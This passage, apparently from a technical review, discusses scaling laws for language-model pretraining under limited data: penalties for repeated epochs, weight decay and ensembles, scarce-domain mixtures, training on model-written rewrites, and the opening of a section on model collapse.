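To fit the law, they trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, for up to 16 epochs. They first estimated the five Chinchilla constants from single-epoch runs, then estimated P from the extra loss in the repeated ones. With a standard weight decay of 0.1, P was 0.023. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the law predicts that training for eight epochs adds 0.20 nats to the loss (0.023 ×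 7 × 1.25). A more flexible version, with separate exponents for epochs, parameters and unique tokens, predicts 0.135 nats for the same case, so the simplest form is only approximate.

The penalty gives each model a best number of epochs. The loss is lowest when one more epoch would lower the data term by exactly as much as it would raise the penalty, which happens at

(1 + R)^(1+β) = βB·U^(1−β)/(P·N)

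With 500 million unique tokens and the fitted constants, the best number of epochs is about 14 for a model with 200 million parameters, 6 for one with 700 million, and fewer than 3 for one with 2.2 billion.

The effective-data formula explained 58 per cent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 95 per cent for the simplest penalty and 99 per cent for the flexible version. The penalty also fitted better than the formula on the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, including some with rising loss, but P was much lower there, at 0.003. Because P differed so much between the two sets of experiments, developers have to measure it for their own training setup.

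### Larger models or more epochs

The two laws imply different uses of extra compute when the text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues also applied their saturating formula to parameters, because a model much too large for its corpus gains little from growing further. The constant was 5.3 for excess parameters and 15.4 for repeated data, so extra parameters lost their value faster than extra epochs. The best use of more compute was therefore to train a relatively small model for longer.

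Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice by training the model that each law predicted would do best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the older law's model had 950 million parameters, trained for 7 epochs, and reached a *perplexity* (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) of 19.3. The newer law's model had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 epochs, and reached 17.7. The ordinary Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated tokens as fresh, led to 10 epochs and a perplexity of 20.4. Two tests with less compute gave the same ranking, with smaller gaps.

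| Part of the loss (nats) | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.838 | 1.838 |
| Parameter term | 0.440 | 0.342 |
| Data term | 0.414 | 0.594 |
| Overfitting penalty | 0.287 | 0.141 |
| Predicted total | 2.979 | 2.915 |
| Measured total | 2.962 | 2.875 |

Both runs use the same compute, so the larger model trains for proportionally fewer epochs. In the flexible version, the penalty rises as the 1.68th power of the extra epochs but only as the 1.35th power of model size. Training a larger model for fewer epochs therefore lowers the penalty, here by enough to outweigh the larger data term.

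The original advice to train smaller models appears to come from a fitting problem. Muennighoff and colleagues took their five Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, which used different software and tokenisation. Lovelace and colleagues tested those constants on the 29 single-epoch runs in the 2023 experiments, which repeated no data. The constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation, while constants fitted to the 29 runs themselves explained 99 per cent. Using the refitted constants raised the constant for excess parameters from 5.3 to about 3,300, so extra parameters no longer lost value, and the older law also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

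For the same 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer law led to a model with 5 billion parameters trained for 2 epochs, and perplexity worsened from 17.7 to 18.2. That model was five times larger than any used to fit the law. At standard weight decay, extra compute seems to stop helping at some point, whether it goes to more parameters or more epochs.

Chai and Xiong also found such a point, but at a much smaller model size. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. This can be reconciled with the successful 2.2-billion-parameter run because that run had 0.7 training tokens per parameter, and their law covers only runs with at least five. They acknowledge that larger models outside this range might do better.

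### Why advice on the number of epochs varies

Larger models need fewer epochs when the amount of unique text is fixed, but not when it grows in proportion to model size. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They also measured how much worse models did with repeated tokens than with the same number of fresh ones. The difference was almost exactly proportional to R·N/U, the quantity in Lovelace and colleagues' simplest penalty.

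The stable optimum is nevertheless hard to reconcile with that penalty. If parameters and unique tokens grow in proportion, R·N/U stays the same for any given number of epochs while the data term keeps shrinking, so repetition has less and less loss to remove. According to the equation for the best number of epochs, that number should halve with each tenfold increase in both parameters and unique tokens. At the scale of a frontier model, even a second epoch would then do harm. Chai and Xiong saw no such decline on web text over a fiftyfold range of model sizes, which suggests that the simplest penalty overestimates the harm from repetition at large scale. Lovelace and colleagues do not claim that their constants hold for frontier models.

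Researchers also disagree about whether more text per parameter makes repetition more or less useful. Qin and colleagues kept the effective-data formula but let R* vary. In their fit, R* falls as fresh tokens per parameter increase, which means repeated data loses value sooner. R* also falls with model size, from about 19 at 14 million parameters to about 4 at 600 million, both with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong found instead that repeated data stays useful for longer when there are more tokens per parameter. In their results, a repeated token is on average worth half a fresh one after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300.

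The difference in methods favours Chai and Xiong's result on this point. Qin and colleagues calculated the value of repeated tokens by inverting a fitted law, while Chai and Xiong read it off measured single-epoch curves for each model size. Where a curve is nearly flat, inversion magnifies small errors in the loss. If the data term is 0.1 nats, for example, an error of 0.005 nats changes the inferred amount of data by about 15 per cent at the C4 exponent. When Chai and Xiong tried inversion on their own runs, the trend disappeared.

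The order of the repeats and the kind of text also matter. Chai and Xiong compared normal epochs with training on one part of the corpus many times before moving to the next. With the same number of repeats, the second method raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while most of the increases they measured from repetition were below 0.1. Models trained on code also got worse after fewer repeats than models trained on prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its best loss, while one trained on books had not yet started to get worse.

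### Weight decay and ensembles

Developers can also reduce overfitting by training with stronger weight decay. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70 per cent, from 0.023 to 0.007.

The likely reason is that memorised details have time to fade between repeats. In the optimiser they used, weight decay shrinks every parameter at each step by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the learning rate. One pass through 200 million tokens took about 3,050 steps. At the peak learning rate, a parameter changed only by weight decay would lose 6 per cent of its value over that pass with a weight decay of 0.1, and 46 per cent with 1.0. Patterns that occur throughout the corpus keep restoring the parameters that encode them. The peculiarities of a single document are reinforced only once per epoch, so the model loses much of what it memorised about them before it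 sees the document again.

Strong weight decay also makes it harder to learn from fresh text, and it raised the loss after a single epoch at every compute budget. It helps only when the data is repeated enough. With 250 million unique tokens, the break-even point under the newer law was about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At three times that budget, the best configuration with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the standard setting. The effective-data formula also worked much better under strong weight decay, explaining 95 per cent of the variation among repeated runs, so its main failure is largely that it describes under-regularised models poorly.

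Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go on a fixed corpus with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens from the DCLM web collection. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, more epochs eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each. The best loss was 3.75 nats.

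They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and larger models now always did better. The losses fitted

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters, so an infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

Averaging the predictions of several models worked better still. Kim and colleagues trained *ensembles*, groups of models that differ only in their random starting values and data order. As they added members with 300 million parameters each, the loss approached an estimated limit of 3.34, and an ensemble of just three had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. This may be because a single model tends to learn to use only one of several useful clues in the text, while independently trained models learn to use different ones. Members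 of a large ensemble worked best when trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so some overfitting in each member is acceptable when the predictions are averaged. The estimated loss was 3.17 if both the number and size of members grew without limit.

By these estimates, the standard recipe would need 2.3 times as much data to match the well-regularised single model and 5.2 times as much to match the ideal ensemble. The second figure depends on two extrapolations, each from only four or five sizes. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that Kim and colleagues actually trained was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much data. Running several models for every prediction takes more compute, but Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble, and it kept 83 per cent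 of that ensemble's improvement.

They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. Part of the improvement came from better settings, since a smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. The 73-billion-token run used the original settings, so the comparison exaggerates how much data the ensemble saved.

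Another remedy is to vary the repeated text. Chai and Xiong randomly changed how words split into tokens on each pass. This made results slightly worse for up to four epochs, but it cut the rise in loss between 4 and 16 epochs from 0.218 to 0.054 bits per byte. Rewriting the documents with a model changes far more than the tokenisation.

### Repeating a small domain inside a large mixture

Developers often have plenty of general text but little in a particular language or subject, so they repeat only the scarce text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs on models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with an effectively unlimited supply of English and measured the loss on German. If a share h of D training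 tokens comes from a target set of T unique tokens, the model trains on each unique target token hD/T times.

The best number of passes through the German text grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20, well above the limit of about four that developers often consider safe. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the English text, which keeps supplying fresh examples and so makes the model less likely to memorise the German. In their scaling law, the value of the target text (here German) levels off with repetition, as in the effective-data formula, but the general text (here English) keeps adding effective data throughout training.

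The best share of scarce text in the training mixture can be very small. With 50 million German tokens available, it was 9.5 per cent for the smallest model and 1.9 per cent for one with 539 million parameters. Each model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German text. Larger models started to overfit sooner than smaller ones but still reached lower losses on German.

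The tolerance for 15 to 20 passes applies to the loss on the scarce domain when no more text from that domain is available. In other settings, repeating part of a corpus can still harm a model. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times noticeably damaged a model. When Chai and Xiong replaced part of a fresh corpus with repeats of a smaller subset, every mixture they tried did worse than fresh data. Spreading the repeats over more documents was slightly better than concentrating them on fewer.

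If high-quality web pages are the scarce part of a mixture, a developer can enlarge that part by relaxing the filter. Sedova and colleagues compared quality thresholds on a sample of web text, measuring loss on the classifier's own examples of good text. After 30 billion training tokens, the top 1 per cent of documents (26 million tokens) gave a best loss of 2.80, while a band covering most of the top 10 per cent gave 2.33. The top 5 per cent had been ahead until about 5 billion tokens. These results agree with those of Goyal and colleagues for images.

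### Coefficient, exponent or limit

Training for a fixed number of epochs mainly changes the coefficient of the data term. In the effective-data formula, four epochs make a corpus of any size worth 3.7 times its size in unique text, so the data term is 37 per cent lower than after one epoch. The exponent for unique text stays the same.

As a fixed corpus is repeated for more epochs, the loss approaches a limit that depends on the amount of unique text. With weak regularisation, the loss may never settle at that limit, because overfitting raises it again. Stronger weight decay and ensembles lower the limit. Kim and colleagues estimated how the lowest loss falls as the corpus grows for the standard recipe, the well-regularised one and the ideal ensemble. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96, so the recipes differed mainly in their coefficients. But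 they fitted each curve's three constants to results from only four corpus sizes, and the range, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, is too short to rule out a small change in exponent.

The exponent could change if the value of repetition depends on the size of the corpus. In Qin and colleagues' fit, R* falls roughly as U^−0.42 for a model of fixed size. While R* is large, the maximum amount of effective data from a corpus therefore grows only as U^0.58, and the data exponent drops from 0.435 to about 0.25. Chai and Xiong find that repeats keep more of their value when there is more text per parameter, which suggests a steeper exponent instead. Training settings can also produce a misleading change in the exponent. In Lovelace and colleagues' single-epoch runs, stronger weight decay alone raised the fitted data exponent from 0.43 to 0.53 and the loss floor by 0.2 nats on the same text.

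Repetition gives a developer who is running out of text a substantial but one-time gain. If balanced scaling requires 2.2 times as much text each year, four epochs postpone the shortage by about 20 months. Even the ceiling of 16.4 times the unique text would cover only about three and a half years of growth, and reaching it would take far more compute than training on the equivalent amount of fresh text.

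## Training on model-written rewrites

A developer can ask a language model to restate a document in another form, then train on the new version instead of repeating the original. When natural text is plentiful, rewrites work best as a supplement to it. Mixtures with about one-third rewrites have given the lowest loss on broad collections of text, while rewrites alone did about as well as natural text alone. Much of this benefit seems to come from knowledge the rewriter learned from other data. But when text is scarce, rewrites can help even if the rewriter learned almost entirely from the same corpus as the model being trained.

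### Rewrites and text without a source

A rewriter might turn a web page into an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers. The new version may be clearer, without the original's menus and broken sentences. It may also present the same facts in a different order. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" trains a model to produce the city after the name, while a question about scientists born in Warsaw trains it to produce the name after the city. The rewriter may also add something it learned elsewhere, such as the meaning of a term the page doesn't define. A generator without a source document can draw only on what it has already learned.

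Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study of more than 1,000 models. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-Instruct, to turn pages from Common Crawl into polished prose or into questions and answers. The same model also wrote textbook chapters from keywords, without a source document. They trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens and measured the loss on 15 collections of English text.

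Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on unfiltered web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. With a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at the larger data budgets. A mixture with one third textbook text overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbook text never did. The speed-up doesn't count the compute spent on rewriting, and unfiltered web text is an easy baseline to beat.

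Kang and colleagues also fitted the Chinchilla formula to each mixture and estimated a lower loss floor for textbook chapters alone than for web text alone. Taken literally, the fits imply that textbook chapters would eventually give lower loss than web text, although they did notably worse in the actual runs. This is a reason to distrust floors fitted separately to each corpus.

### A floor that depends on the rewrite fraction

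Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, put the share of rewrites into the scaling law and charge for the compute that rewriting takes. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, of which a fraction R are rewrites, their law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

The first two terms are the ones in the Chinchilla formula. F is a penalty for repeating natural text, adapted from the law of Lovelace and colleagues, and it is zero while there is enough natural text for a single pass. The new element is the floor:

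E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

A model with unlimited size and data would learn to reproduce its training mixture exactly, so its test loss would depend only on how well the mixture covered the test text. Roberts and colleagues divide the test text into a part that natural text covers better, with weight λₙ, and a part that rewrites cover better, with weight λₛ. The constants ρₙ and ρₛ describe how well the other source covers each part. Adding rewrites raises the loss on the first part and lowers it on the second, so the best fraction of rewrites can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

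If the test text came from the same source as the natural training text, the floor would be lowest with no rewrites. Within this theory, rewrites can lower the floor only when the test text includes something the natural corpus underrepresents.

The law also assumes that rewrites leave both exponents and both coefficients unchanged.

Reading a source token takes a rewriter with Nᵣ parameters about 2Nᵣ operations, and writing a new token takes another 2Nᵣ. The total compute is therefore

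C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

This assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source. Roberts and colleagues do not count the compute used to train the rewriter, but for each model they count all the compute used to generate its rewrites, even though a developer could reuse the same rewrites for many models.

### The best fraction for general text

In the first of two settings, natural text was unlimited and the rewriter was an outside model. The natural text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had labeled educational. SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, had rewritten these pages as FAQs, tutorials, tables and mathematical explanations. Roberts and colleagues trained grids of models at eleven fractions of rewritten text, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and added larger runs on natural text alone, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. They measured the loss on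 Paloma, a collection of 16 text sources ranging from Wikipedia to forums and code. They reported it in bits per byte, the loss divided by the length of the text in bytes, so that it does not depend on how the text is split into tokens.

The estimated best fraction of rewrites rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32 per cent at 10²². To test the forecast, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 76 billion tokens, 32 per cent of them rewrites. Its loss was 1.1 per cent lower than predicted. They also did three more runs of the same size with other fractions. The table compares the measured changes in loss with the changes in the floor calculated from the constants of the final fit, which includes the 32 per cent run.

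| Rewrite fraction | Change in fitted floor (bits per byte) | Measured change at 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.076 | No run |
| 32% | −0.082 | −0.078 |
| 50% | −0.080 | −0.073 |
| 100% | −0.015 | −0.009 |

The forecast is impressive because none of the mixed runs behind it used more than 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a hundredth of the compute of the test. The results of all four large runs were 0.9 to 1.4 per cent below their forecasts, so the errors mostly cancel when comparing fractions. However, the curve is very flat. According to the fitted floor, a mix with 10 per cent rewrites already brings more than 90 per cent of the possible improvement, and any fraction from 10 to 50 per cent gives nearly the same result.

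The best fraction rises with compute because larger models take more compute to train per token, while the compute needed to rewrite a token stays the same. At 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the compute-optimal model has about 290 million parameters, and rewriting a token with SmolLM2 takes about four times as much compute as training on it. For the 22-billion-parameter model, rewriting a token takes about 5 per cent as much compute as training on it. If rewriting took no compute, the law would give a best fraction of about 33 per cent at every scale, so the rise is not evidence that larger models learn more from rewrites.

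Kang and colleagues, who did not count the compute used for rewriting, also found that the best share of polished prose was about 30 per cent at every scale they tested. This figure is approximate because their finer grid had no mixture between 20 and 50 per cent, but it is close to the optimum found when rewriting compute is ignored. Both studies found little or no benefit from replacing all the natural text.

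Kang and colleagues disagree with Roberts and colleagues about whether the best share of rewritten text changes with scale when the compute used for rewriting is ignored. In Kang's experiments, the best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50 to 30 per cent as models and datasets grew, and high shares of synthetic text worked less well for larger models. The law of Roberts and colleagues rules out such changes. The improvements they measured at nine compute budgets, spanning a 3,333-fold range, lay close to a single curve, which supports the law. It may hold for their mixture of four styles but not for every style on its own.

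Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis projected that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against this. The situations differ, though, because the projection was for paraphrases of a fixed corpus, while the large run was not short of fresh text.

If rewrites lower the floor, they would be more valuable at larger scales, because no amount of extra natural text could make up the difference. Roberts and colleagues estimate that at 10²² FLOPs a model trained only on natural text would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture. Another fit to largely the same runs gives 12 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 45. Predictions that depend on a small difference between floors are evidently very sensitive to how the curves are fitted.

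### What the outside rewriter supplied

The effect of rewrites varied widely across the 16 sources in the average. At 32 per cent rewrites, the loss on program code fell from 1.106 to 0.694 bits per byte, which accounts for a third of the improvement in the average. The five social-media sources account for another 43 per cent. On Wikipedia, C4 and RefinedWeb, the loss changed by 0.01 or less, and the estimated best fraction of rewrites was zero throughout the measured range. A developer interested only in ordinary web prose would therefore have little reason to use 32 per cent rewrites.

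The rewrites probably helped mainly by filling gaps that the educational filter had left, since educational web pages contain little code or casual conversation and SmolLM2 had trained on much broader data. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with the DCLM collection, on which models already reached lower losses, the best fraction fell to 8 per cent and the improvement shrank from 0.082 to 0.006 bits per byte.

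In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, rewrites are less likely to have helped by filling gaps in the natural text, which was an unfiltered crawl. The crawl's word frequencies were closer to the test sets' than the rewrites' were, yet adding rewrites lowered the loss. The rewrites may have helped more by presenting the same material more cleanly.

For mathematics and code, the estimated best fraction of rewrites reached 100 per cent within the range of the small runs. At 10²² FLOPs, training only on rewrites lowered the loss from 1.33 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 on code. SmolLM2 had been trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code, so its rewrites were a better source of both than the web pages, which mostly lacked them. The law was less accurate for these subjects. At the predicted optimum for each, the loss was 14 per cent above the forecast for mathematics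 and 32 per cent above it for code.

A lower loss also did not always mean better answers. With 32 per cent rewrites, the loss on question-answering tests fell from 0.731 to 0.700, but accuracy rose only from 61.9 to 62.2 per cent. With rewrites alone, the loss was 0.719, still below the original 0.731, but accuracy dropped to 59.4 per cent. On TheoremQA, whose questions require university-level theorems, the loss rose from 2.79 to 3.14 when rewrites made up half of the training text.

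### When the rewriter has read nothing else

A frontier developer cannot rely on a stronger model to write training data, and may also run short of text. Roberts and colleagues simulated this with a fixed set of 5 billion natural tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and paired each with a rewriter of the same size, pretrained for one pass over the same tokens. Since a model that has only been pretrained does not follow instructions, they fine-tuned each rewriter on 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much more capable model.

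The compute budgets ranged from 3 to 24 times what one pass through the natural text needs. Rewriting with a model of the same size raises the total compute per training token by two thirds. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best fraction of rewrites rose from 13 per cent at the smallest budget to 71 per cent at the largest. The 71 per cent mixture still included nearly five passes through the natural text, along with about 58 billion tokens of rewrites.

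The table shows the loss of the 3-billion-parameter model at the largest budget.

| Training text | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Natural text only, 24 passes | 1.512 |
| Natural text only, best point during that run | 1.241 |
| Rewrites only | 1.264 |
| 71% rewrites, 29% natural text | about 1.165 |

Most of the difference from the 24-pass run is overfitting, which a developer can avoid by stopping earlier. At all four model sizes, the best mixture still did better than the best run on natural text at any budget. Fractions chosen using a law fitted to the smaller budgets also worked well at the two largest, with losses at most 1.14 per cent above those of the best fraction tested.

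This improvement is surprising at first because processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about anything else, a theorem known as the data processing inequality. A rewriter trained only on the 5 billion tokens can combine them and add random variation, but it has no other source of facts. The rewrites would be worthless to an ideal learner that had already drawn every possible conclusion from the original text.

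Real models are far from ideal learners. This one started to overfit after about three passes, presumably before it had learned everything the text could teach. Rewriting uses extra compute to help a model learn more from the same text. A rewriter can draw on what it learned from all the other pages when it rewrites one, so the result may connect facts from separate documents. The rewrite also uses different words, which makes memorising the exact wording less useful. Computer-vision researchers have long trained models on cropped or blurred copies of photographs for similar reasons, even though a blurred copy contains less information than the original.

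In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the connections between documents by training a generator on related documents from the pretraining corpus. The generator then writes new documents, and they train on these alongside the originals. They report that the new documents are more than paraphrases, because the generator picks out an underlying idea and writes a new text around it. In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model improved without any outside generator.

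The case for rewriting without outside knowledge has two weak points. The first is the 7 million tokens from GLM-5.2, which may have taught the rewriter more than how to follow instructions, even though they amount to only 0.14 per cent of the size of the natural corpus. When Roberts and colleagues instead fine-tuned a rewriter with the longer procedure used for SmolLM2, the loss fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average. Two of the 16 sources, program code and a mixed collection called RedPajama, accounted for 80 per cent of this reduction. So fine-tuning data can apparently pass on knowledge that the original corpus lacks.

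The second weak point is the baseline. Roberts and colleagues took their training settings from a search on fresh text, but Kim and colleagues had found that repeated text needs much stronger weight decay. Rewrites would improve less on a better-regularised baseline.

The results by subject are consistent with the idea that such rewrites present existing information in new forms rather than add new facts. On mathematics and code, the best mixture beat natural text at every budget. On questions that test factual knowledge, natural text alone was better at small budgets, and for the smallest model it was better at all but one budget.

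### Many versions of one document

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used the stronger baseline in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, but their rewriter was an outside model, Llama 3.1 8B. As in their earlier study, they used 200 million tokens from DCLM. The best 300-million-parameter model trained on natural text alone reached a loss of 3.55 nats. They then had Llama rewrite every document up to 32 times as an encyclopaedia article.

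Loss on held-out web text fell steadily to 3.41 nats as the number of rewrites grew, levelling off near 32 rewrites. The baseline would have needed 1.48 times as much natural text to match this loss. The test text came from the same collection as the natural training text, so the floor in the law of Roberts and colleagues could not have fallen. The rewrites must instead have helped the model learn more from a limited number of documents. The law doesn't capture this effect because in it, rewrites change only the floor and the repetition penalty.

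Ordinary training shuffles the rewrites as if they were unrelated. Kim and colleagues instead joined all the versions of a document into one long *megadoc*, with the original at the end. This raised the saving from 1.48 to 1.64 times the natural text. Another kind of megadoc splits the original into pieces and inserts, before each new piece, a generated explanation of how it follows from the text so far. This kind worked best, raising the saving to 1.80 times. The advantage over shuffled rewrites grew from 0.02 nats with 4 generated passages per document to 0.07 nats with 32.

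Megadocs seem to help mainly by delaying overfitting. They raised the best number of passes through the natural text from 16 to 32 and let models train for five times as many steps. When Kim and colleagues kept the settings that were best for shuffled rewrites, megadocs still gave a lower loss, but their advantage no longer grew as the number of generated passages increased.

Using rewrites to save text takes a lot of compute. The 32 rewrites per document come to about 3.7 billion tokens. If the rewriter rereads the document for each one, producing them takes roughly seven times as much compute as training the 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. Balanced scaling requires 2.2 times as much text each year, so reducing the text needed by a factor of 1.8 would delay a shortage by about nine months.

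It is hard to tell how much of this benefit comes from the larger rewriter's knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that if rewrites only transferred knowledge, a stronger student should gain less, but a student five times larger gained more. This suggests that knowledge transfer isn't the only benefit, though the larger student was still weaker than the rewriter and may have absorbed more from it.

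They also tried text generated without a source document by a model that had trained on the same 200 million tokens. Such text can improve a single model, but it did not lower the loss that an ensemble approaches as it grows (3.32 nats with it and 3.31 without). Rewrites and megadocs lowered that limit by at least 0.12 nats. The difference may come from starting with a document or from using an outside model to rewrite it, because the experiment changed both.

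### The reported plateau at 300 billion tokens

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the most cited estimate of when synthetic data stops helping. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, they report that improvements level off near 300 billion tokens. They fine-tuned pretrained models on synthetic mathematics problems, so this is not a limit on rewrites in a pretraining corpus.

Their method starts with 520,000 mathematical web pages. One large model extracts concepts from the pages, combines concepts that often occur together and writes new questions, and another model writes the answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million examples and measured the error on MATH, a set of competition problems. The results fitted

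error = B/(Dₗ + D^β) + E

where Dₗ accounts for what the model had already learned about the task before fine-tuning. Curves fitted to smaller datasets correctly predicted the results for the largest, with 60.0 per cent accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.3 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one.

The largest dataset had 4.5 billion tokens, so the plateau is an extrapolation by a factor of 67. At one trillion tokens, the fitted curves give an accuracy of 83.1 per cent for the smaller model and 82.6 per cent for the larger one. A smaller model is unlikely to overtake a larger one from the same family on the same data, so the fitted limit is probably wrong for at least one of them.

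A smaller experiment by Qin, Dong and colleagues helps explain what causes saturation. They generated up to 300,000 questions from 2,000 web pages, using different methods. Rephrasing the questions already on those pages soon stopped helping, while questions that combined concepts in new ways kept improving the results up to 150 questions per page. The saturation point for synthetic data therefore depends on how much the generator varies the content and isn't a fixed number of tokens.

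### How capable the generator has to be

If rewrites mainly transferred knowledge, larger generators should write better training data. Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote better training data than the 3-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and its rewrites into polished prose were consistently worse. The student models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion tokens, of which at most 20 per cent were rewrites.

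Other studies put the threshold lower. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Maini and colleagues in which a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters kept most of the benefit of one with 7 billion. They also cite *BeyondWeb*, a 2025 study of rewriting at the scale of trillions of tokens, which found little further benefit from rewriters with more than about 3 billion parameters. *BeyondWeb* also warns that simple rewriting methods may bring only modest improvements at great cost.

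Rewriter size may matter more when rewrites dominate the mixture. In the 5-billion-token setting, Roberts and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on text from rewriters of different sizes. When rewrites made up 13 per cent of the mixture, a rewriter with 550 million parameters gave a slightly lower loss than one with 3 billion. With rewrites alone, the smaller rewriter gave a loss 0.069 bits per byte higher than the larger one. Natural text presumably compensates for a weak rewriter's mistakes. The rewriters' mistakes included wrong arithmetic and invented details, but nobody measured how often they occurred.

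### Whether a student can surpass its generator

A student model can do better on some sources than the model that wrote its synthetic training text, contrary to a common objection to synthetic data. In the 22-billion-parameter run by Roberts and colleagues, a student trained with 32 per cent rewrites had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 Paloma sources, after about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Its average loss was still slightly higher, at 0.983 compared with 0.972.

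The rewriter was the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2. Instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the original SmolLM2 had a lower average loss of 0.943. The table counts the sources on which each large run beat either version, excluding ties.

| Rewrite fraction | Average loss | Better than the rewriter | Better than the original SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
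| 0% | 1.061 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 32% | 0.983 | 10 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 50% | 0.988 | 6 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The student trained only on natural text beat the rewriter on six sources, which is not surprising because the student has 13 times as many parameters. Adding rewrites helped the student beat the rewriter on four more, by small margins. The student trained only on rewrites did not beat the rewriter on any source. This suggests that the student needed natural text to beat the rewriter, even though the rewrites lowered the average loss.

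In the 5-billion-token setting, students trained on mixtures consistently did better than their rewriters. But each rewriter had made only one pass through the natural text, while its student was trained with at least three times as much compute. The comparison shows that a weaker rewriter can still be useful, but a student with so much more training would probably have surpassed its rewriter even without the rewrites.

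A stricter test uses the same model as rewriter and student. Kotha and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite a limited set of documents and then trained the same model on its own rewrites, as Kim and colleagues describe. It became better at answering factual questions. A rewriter has the document in its context, so it can restate facts that it could not have recalled from memory, and training on the rewrites then helps it learn them. When a generator works without a source, its own knowledge and errors are a more serious limit on what its students can learn.

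## Model collapse as a change in the scaling law

*Model collapse* is the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. Text that a generator writes without a source document contains fewer rare facts and expressions than the text it learned from. Several mathematical analyses describe model collapse as an extra floor in the data scaling law, where error falls normally at first and then stops falling, however much synthetic data the developer adds. In one analysis, even a small share of synthetic data creates such a floor. Language models get worse when they train only on one another's output, but the clearest evidence of a floor comes from arithmetic tasks and small image networks.

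### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and used it again in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They define it as a process in which each generation of models produces output that ends up in the next generation's training data. Models first lose information about rare cases, which is called early collapse. By late collapse, their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

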